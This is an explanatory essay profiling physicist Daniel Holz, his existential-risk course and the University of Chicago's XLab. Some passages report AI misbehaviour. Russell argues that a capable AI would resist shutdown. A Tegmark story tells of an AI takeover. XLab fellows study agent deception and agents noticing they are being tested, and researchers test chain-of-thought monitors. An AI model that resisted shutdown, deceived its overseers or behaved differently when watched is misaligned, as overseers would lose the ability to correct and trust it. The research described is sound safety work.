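He recommended *The Doomsday Machine*, by the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, as mandatory reading on this. In the Cuban missile crisis, Holz said, neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev was irrational or wanted to end civilization. They came close anyway, through miscommunication, mistakes, and a poor grasp of who controlled which weapons, including nuclear torpedoes, so leaders' good intentions are not much protection.

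The world's survival so far is weak evidence that muddling through works, which supports Holz's skepticism about it. Two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, the world would have had a 46 percent chance of reaching 2026 without one, and at 2 percent a year, about a 21 percent chance.

However, Holz's objection creates a problem for his own estimate. He called 1 percent a year "very optimistic," but that compounds to 63 percent over a century, which is more than his figure for all causes combined. Writing down an equation would expose this kind of mismatch. Perhaps he expects the risk to fall, or thinks civilization would survive many nuclear wars, or was objecting to the complacent tone more than to the number.

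He also thinks the nuclear danger is growing. In January 2026, with New START about to lapse, UChicago News quoted him as saying there would be "nothing preventing a runaway nuclear arms race." He worries more about a race between three powers than the old one between two. He compared it to the three-body problem in physics, in which three objects pulling on one another have no generally stable arrangement. This is only an analogy, but arithmetic supports his worry. Two countries can both accept parity, but if each of three insists on having more warheads than the other two combined, no set of numbers will satisfy them all.

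Shapira's best point is about irreversibility. Nuclear missiles can't be called back either, but Holz's definition of doom allows for survivors who might eventually rebuild, while extinction would leave nobody to do so. Holz says he cares about the long-term survival of humanity and would put a "huge penalty" on any technology that could cut its future short. By that standard, a 10 percent chance of extinction is worse than a 10 percent chance of collapse, and a P(doom) that combines them hides the difference. This gives some support to treating AI separately, as long as losing control would mean extinction, which Holz won't vouch for.

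The argument was liveliest over climate change, which Shapira is relaxed about because he expects people to invent solutions. He thinks spraying sulfur dioxide into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet and delay the problem by fifty years, and that engineers will have better tools by then. Holz asked why the same faith in invention shouldn't apply to AI.

Shapira answered that invention works by trial and error. If developers had fifty years and a reset button for every AI that went rogue, he would trust the profit motive to solve the problem. Without the button, they might not get another try after the first bad failure. Holz said the same is true of climate. Any remedy takes a decade or several to work, so it will be too late if the world waits until the damage is unbearable. Sulfur dioxide would lower the temperature but leave the acidification and other chemical changes, and he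 doubts it would scale up far enough. He compared trusting in such a fix to trusting AI to come up with a magic solution to AI, and said he believes in neither.

Holz is right that the two cases have the same form. But they differ in how much time there is, and Shapira has the stronger argument on that point, at least if superintelligence is as near as he thinks, because fifty years of warning is more useful than two. The conversation barely changed either of their views. Shapira raised his upper estimate of the chance that climate change becomes a mass killer from 1 percent to 2 percent.

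### Pausing, regulating and who decides

Holz said he would have "no problem with a pause" in AI development and that it would likely be better for the world, but he wasn't sure it was the place to "put all our chips." He compared the question to an old argument among opponents of nuclear weapons. Nearly everyone wants to avoid nuclear war, and many want no nuclear weapons at all, but abolition within a year isn't realistic. Some therefore work on arms control, while others object that arms control makes a world with nuclear weapons feel stable enough to keep. Holz thinks an AI pause may be similarly unrealistic because so much money is going into AI and relations between the major powers are so poor.

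He therefore wants to prepare for continued development through regulation and major investment in safety research. He mentioned New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for developers of the most powerful models, and similar efforts in California and Europe. But he said he couldn't point to any one measure that would make everything fine. Shapira suggested preparing now for a later pause, and Holz agreed that this was common sense.

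Holz thinks many company leaders privately acknowledge the dangers and have concluded that the benefits are worth the risk. He doubts that the people with "the most to gain from those technologies" should set the acceptable level of risk for everyone. Some leaders say they would welcome regulation if it applied worldwide, while others reply that global agreement and verification are too hard. "That may all be true," Holz said, "but nonetheless, we should try."

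Later events in 2026 supported part of this. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on ways to slow automated AI development. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), when Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he hears the same people express fear. Holz had guessed something close to this in February. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Professor med KI-advarsel* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for stricter rules and a slower pace, with support from Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

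Amodei's follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is more specific than anything Holz has proposed. It calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause, while Holz would welcome one but doubts it will happen. In practice, though, they want similar things. Letting governments block a training run would also meet Holz's objection to leaving the decision with the companies.

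It wouldn't remove the suspicion about motives. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, said in September that the American companies were asking for rules that would keep them in first place by slowing down everyone behind them. Holz's point about conflicts of interest also applies here, since a company leader with a stake in the answer is a poor judge of how much slowing down is enough, even when he is sincerely asking for it.

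### The Manhattan Project comparison

Holz's comparison of AI with the Manhattan Project dates from that same month. 凤凰网 took it from an American news report of September 25 without naming the outlet, so his words here come from a Chinese translation. In it, Holz described AI as a new and extraordinarily powerful technology, as atomic power once was. The interviewer also brought up a researcher's estimate, presumably Hubinger's, that AI has a roughly 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. Holz said the world could at last begin to discuss these risks. He seems mostly glad that the number got people talking, while Gold worries that such a number misleads the public.

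The comparison describes people's behavior well. In both cases the builders were among the first to warn of the danger, and rivalry between states gave everyone a reason to hurry. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin describe Nobel laureates calling in July 2026 for a halt to the arms races in both AI and nuclear weapons.

The nuclear comparison works less well as an account of the technology. 凤凰网's writer lists several differences. The bomb was a secret government project, while private companies build most AI. Physicists could predict what a bomb would do, but developers can't fully explain why a large AI model makes a given decision. Nuclear technology has the International Atomic Energy Agency, while AI has no such body. The last difference is weaker because governments founded that agency only in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima.

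AI differs from the atomic bomb in two more ways that matter for Holz's argument. A bomb has no aims, so nothing in the history of 1945 resembles a misaligned system that works against its makers. Experts also disagree far more today, which makes it harder to follow the advice to listen to the scientists who built the technology. By the end of 1945 nobody doubted that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, whereas Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the chance of doom below 0.1%, according to Shapira.

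Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws the lesson that scientists have considerable influence, and with it a moral and political responsibility. The Manhattan Project is a strange example of that influence, because the government ignored both the Franck Report and the petition that followed. Once the army had the bomb, its inventors had little say in its use. The leaders of AI companies are better placed than Szilard and Franck were, because they still control what they have built and could slow their own work without government permission.

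## The "Are We Doomed?" course and the Existential Risk Laboratory

Holz also teaches these dangers to undergraduates. Before COVID-19 appeared, he and James Evans, a sociologist who directs the University of Chicago's Knowledge Lab, designed a course on the end of civilization. When they taught it over Zoom in spring 2021, they scrambled to add material on the pandemic. More than 75 students enrolled.

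Holz said in University of Chicago Magazine's *Are we doomed?* that the main task was to build awareness: "We should not take the existence of civilization for granted." He sometimes started public lectures by asking who was worried about nuclear Armageddon, and the only people who ever raised their hands had been alive during the Cuban missile crisis.

The class meets once a week for almost three hours. Students read about a danger beforehand, a guest gives a talk, and at least an hour goes to discussion. There are films and novels to go with the readings. Holz and Evans's *Are We Doomed?* (2021) and the 2024 syllabus by Holz and Evans each cover nine weeks:

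| Week | Spring 2021 | Winter 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear war (Rachel Bronson) | Nuclear war (Rachel Bronson) |
| 2 | Climate change (Sivan Kartha) | AI (Geoffrey Hinton) |
| 3 | Disinformation (Herbert Lin) | Uncertainty and apocalypse (David Wallace-Wells) |
| 4 | AI (Stuart Russell) | Climate change (David Archer) |
| 5 | Inequality and conflict (Dipesh Chakrabarty) | Misinformation and conflict (Carl Bergstrom) |
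| 6 | Government policy (Jerry Brown) | Utopia and dystopia (Jacqueline Feke) |
| 7 | Pandemics (Suzet McKinney) | Government policy (Jerry Brown) |
| 8 | The future of existential threats (Martin Rees) | Pandemics (Asha George) |
| 9 | Art and speculative design (Patrick Jagoda) | The future of existential threats (Martin Rees) |

### "Revolt of the Machines"

The AI week had the same title and the same two topics, superintelligence and the alignment problem, in both years. Holz was therefore teaching misalignment almost five years before Shapira complained that the Clock statement left it out. This makes it easier to believe Holz's claim that he has the problem in mind when he reads the statement, but it also makes the omission stranger.

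In 2021 the guest was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who also wrote two of the four readings. Russell argues that the danger comes from giving a machine a fixed objective. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so a very capable machine would sacrifice whatever its instructions left out. It would also resist being switched off, because it couldn't achieve its objective while off. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, which would give them a reason to ask and to accept correction. The other two readings were a chapter on unaligned AI from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and the opening of Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, a story about a company that uses a secret AI system to take over the world.

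Holz still counted AI among the threats "waiting in the wings" when he talked about that year's class. By January 2024, ChatGPT had been out for more than a year, and AI had moved from the fourth week of the course to the second. The guest that week was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers.

Hinton also co-wrote the first reading, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which warns that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. It asks companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. Students also read its policy supplement and a Center for AI Safety page that sorts AI catastrophes into malicious use, races between developers, accidents inside organizations, and rogue AI systems. The last required reading, kept from 2021, was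 Russell's reply to experts who see no need to worry, including those who think people could always switch the machine off.

Russell's chapter on how to build safer machines was now optional. The emphasis had shifted from his technical proposal to what companies and governments should do while nobody has a proven method for making AI safe. That seems right for an introductory class in 2024, when the systems were already on the market. AI also came up in the misinformation week, which included a proposal in *Nature* for an international scientific panel on digital technologies such as ChatGPT, modeled on the one for climate change. For the week on utopia and dystopia, students read E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops," in which people depend on a machine for everything and then it breaks down.

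The AI readings are heavily one-sided, however. None of them argues that the risk from superintelligence is small, and Russell presents the skeptics to refute them. The 2024 climate material was more varied, with warnings alongside the introduction to Hannah Ritchie's *Not the End of the World* and an essay by Wallace-Wells on why the outlook had improved. Holz said of the 2021 class, in a university release on Newswise, that it was "not a class where we came in with an agenda." A good skeptical reading on AI would have made that more convincing, and Holz could have invited a guest from his own university, where some computer scientists think the fears are exaggerated.

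Even so, the course doesn't seem to have made everyone worry about AI. UChicago News asked Audrey Scott, a student majoring in astrophysics and anthropology, for the scariest scenario. Scott said that almost everything else comes down to nuclear weapons: "it's all nuclear in the end." Holz answered the same question with nuclear war, climate change and disinformation. Neither mentioned AI, though Hinton had visited a couple of months earlier. Rivka Galchen, a staff writer at The New Yorker, spent a semester observing the class and reported on it for the magazine, according to its *What Do We Know About How the World Might End?* (2024).

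The next edition of the course may have more alarming readings. Holz told Shapira in February 2026 that it would probably include *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and that he finds many of Yudkowsky's arguments compelling. Four months later, *Physics Today* still listed the class among XLab's activities.

### Teaching doom without despair

Holz told University of Chicago Magazine that it is hard "to inform people without leaving them despondent." He objects to despair because people who feel overwhelmed don't act.

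Art became more central to the course than Holz and Evans had planned. Films and novels gave students from different majors something in common to talk about and showed them several possible futures. The 2021 class ended with a talk by Patrick Jagoda on speculative design and an assignment to make "one modest object" from the year 2051, which could be a comic, a song, a flyer or a piece of software. According to the syllabus, students were to imagine a world that had overcome some major threat, since dystopias are usually easier to think up.

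The projects included a "recipe" for clean water, a version of the children's book *Goodnight Moon* "Adapted for Doom", and an architect's portfolio of doomsday bunkers. The magazine concluded from the projects that many students seemed to have come away with hope. But the assignment had told students to try to be hopeful, so the projects are weak evidence of how they felt. Judging by the bunkers, some students seem not to have followed that instruction.

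In 2024 Scott and some classmates made a board game in which players survive disasters and collect technology until they become a spacefaring civilization. They based it on Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why humanity sees no sign of other civilizations in such a large, old universe. One grim answer is that civilizations destroy themselves first. Scott thought grief was the wrong response to the course because finishing grieving would mean giving up, though she saw some use in the anger and bargaining. She said that seeing other people take the questions seriously "makes me feel not alone."

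That is about the best result the teachers could hope for, but it comes from one student in an article by the university's own news service. A student who found the class unbearable and dropped it would be unlikely to appear there. Holz was less steady than Scott. On whether we are doomed, he said, "my answer varies." He also said there were times in the class when "you'd just rather not know," and that it would be much easier to work on black holes.

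### Why Holz founded XLab

Students kept telling Holz they wanted to learn about these risks and make a difference, but he had "nothing to offer them." The Bulletin has its offices on campus, but it has no formal connection with the university and isn't a research unit. He told Shapira there was nowhere else to send them, because existential risk had no real research community, journal or major.

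The claim about the research community is too strong. Rees, who spoke in both editions of the course, had cofounded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. The center's *About us* page describes a full-time team of fourteen that had grown since its first postdoctoral researchers arrived in 2015. *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, by Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, introduced a special issue of the journal *Futures* on catastrophic and existential risk. Many of the papers in that issue came from a Cambridge conference.

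Holz's claim about journals and majors holds up better, since a special issue is not a journal devoted to the field. However, Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) reports that Cambridge started a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience in 2025, with about 30 students from 14 countries in its first class. Cambridge plans to admit its first PhD students in fall 2027. Neither program is an undergraduate major, but they give Chicago undergraduates a way to specialize after they graduate.

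Single courses are easier to find. Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts, began teaching "The End of the World and What Comes After" in spring 2021, the same season as the Zoom class in Chicago. Montgomery (2023), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, assigned students at Reed College 1,826 pages of reading on dangers from AI to asteroids. The Brown Daily Herald's *Existential threats and future languages* (2026) describes a philosophy course at Brown with almost the same title as Holz's. Holz wants to go beyond single courses. He told Physics Today that the ultimate goal is "to create a new discipline" that deals with existential threats together. XLab plans to offer a degree eventually, and by July 2023 it was already aiming for a minor.

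XLab formed gradually. Its summer fellowship began in 2022. According to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the lab was formerly the Chicago School of Existential Risk. By spring 2023 it was taking applications as XLab, although University of Chicago Magazine that year still described it as in the planning stages. It is now part of the university's Physical Sciences Division. A 2026 job advertisement, the University of Chicago's *XLab Nuclear Program Lead*, describes "a small, grant-funded team" and a post that will last as long as the funding does.

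Much of that money comes from organizations that already believe in the cause. Future of Life Institute's *The University of Chicago* (2023) records a grant of $380,000. Tegmark, whose book is on Holz's reading list, started the institute. Open Philanthropy recommended $285,000 and then, in 2025, another $380,800, part of which went to a partner organization in Berkeley. The three awards total a little over $1 million. Such funding is normal for a young field, but it means XLab's budget depends on people who share its premise and so are unlikely to press it on whether that premise is right.

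### The summer fellowship

XLab's main program is the Summer Research Fellowship, in which students spend ten weeks on campus working on their own projects. More than 100 people have taken part since 2022. The 2026 fellowship was open to students and early-career researchers with permission to work in the United States, as Roe explained in *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab*. XLab planned for 15 to 20 fellows and offered each $10,000, a dorm room and meals, plus $4,000 in computing credit for those doing technical work. In 2025, fellows who lived on campus got $7,500, according to the University of Chicago.

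Rather than working as research assistants, fellows each pick a question, argue for its importance, choose the methods and write something substantial, such as a journal article or a white paper. A research manager checks in regularly, but fellows have to find their own expert adviser, with help from the staff. Roe justifies giving beginners so much freedom by arguing that the AI safety literature is still shallow, so a dedicated junior researcher can reach the frontier in months. That is plausible for a narrow question, but it is also a reason to supervise fellows carefully, because beginners' mistakes are harder to catch when there are few settled results to check their work against.

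The range of subjects has narrowed. *Applications open! UChicago Existential Risk Laboratory's 2023 Summer Research Fellowship* invited projects on AI, biosecurity, extreme climate change and nuclear safety. The 2025 program still covered pathogens and climate-driven migration. The 2026 call was limited to AI safety and security, nuclear security, or the overlap between them.

This is odd for a lab whose founder insists that the dangers belong together. Holz told Physics Today that students don't find it satisfying to be told to "pick only one threat." There is a decent case for the overlap because, as Roe points out, very few researchers know both AI and nuclear weapons well. Funding may be another reason, since Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* (2025) shows that the 2025 grants came through a request for work on risks from transformative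 AI.

### Checking other people's results

Past fellows have worked on nuclear winter, on wastewater testing to monitor pandemics, and on deception and situational awareness in AI agents (for instance, whether an agent can tell that someone is testing it). XLab also tries to prepare students for such work. Holz told Shapira about an AI safety primer on the lab's website for students who want to catch up. *Introducing the XLab AI Security Guide* describes a self-study guide in which students redo small versions of influential papers. It starts with adversarial attacks on image classifiers. In the simplest of these, the attacker works out which way to nudge each pixel to increase the classifier's error, then nudges them all by an amount too small for a person to notice. This early material isn't directly relevant to existential risk, according to the guide, but the rest of the field builds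 on it.

The most useful project may be the students' systematic attempt to reproduce published AI safety results, which Holz described in February 2026. He said they were doing this partly because peer review in the field is weak, and that some results had failed to replicate. He didn't say which, so other researchers can't yet act on the information.

That summer XLab ran a second fellowship, Second Look, for this kind of work. *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* explains that some important safety research never gets repeated on the newest models, and a finding about an old model may not hold for a much more capable one. In one reassuring case it reports, Google researchers had tested whether a monitor can catch bad behavior by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and their results still held for models like GPT-5.5. Second Look fellows also reproduced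 all three core claims of a paper by Stevinson and colleagues on why adversarial attacks work. Replication suits students well because the original paper supplies the question and the method, and the answer is useful whether or not the original finding holds.

Another project uses AI tools to map the world's AI data centers. Holz says the map would help researchers see how AI is developing, but a government that feared a rival was about to build superintelligence could use it as a list of targets. If data centers get their own small nuclear reactors, the targets will include those too. He called it "a very complicated project," and one complication is presumably whether to publish the full map.

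### The Nobel laureates

In summer 2025 XLab organized the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which brought laureates and nuclear experts to campus. According to the university's job advertisement, 129 laureates signed the resulting declaration. Holz called its recommendations concrete and achievable, and said the organizers had presented them and would do so again at the United Nations.

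The assembly follows the Bulletin's old approach, in which scientists use their standing to warn governments. It was good to have the experts there, because a Nobel Prize in medicine doesn't make someone an authority on deterrence. So far governments have moved the other way, with New START lapsing the following February.

### Does any of this change what students do?

Holz's best example of influence is a former student who, he says, played "a major role" in getting New York's RAISE Act passed. He gave no name or details, and many people contribute to passing a bill like that. A better-documented example, from Physics Today, is Jo Jiao, a math and philosophy student who helped start XLab's undergraduate AI safety group. The group hosts speakers and runs its own fellowship, so at least some students are now recruiting others.

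The rest of the evidence is mostly head counts and testimonials. *(Applications Open!) UChicago XLab Summer Research Fellowship 2024* quotes a past fellow who had known nobody interested in existential risk before the program and valued meeting others who were. That is a real benefit, and probably a common one, but XLab chose the quotation for an advertisement.

Careers will also be hard to interpret. The 2026 call sought people with a "demonstrated commitment" to working on AI safety or nuclear security. If most of them go on to do so, XLab can't take much credit, because they were already headed there. A fairer test would compare what fellows and applicants who narrowly missed a place are working on a few years later. For the course, Holz and Evans could give students the same short questionnaire in the first and last weeks, asking what they know about each danger, how likely they think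 it is, and whether they feel able to do anything about it. With 75 students in a class, even a short questionnaire would provide better evidence about despair than a table of handmade objects imagined as coming from 2051.
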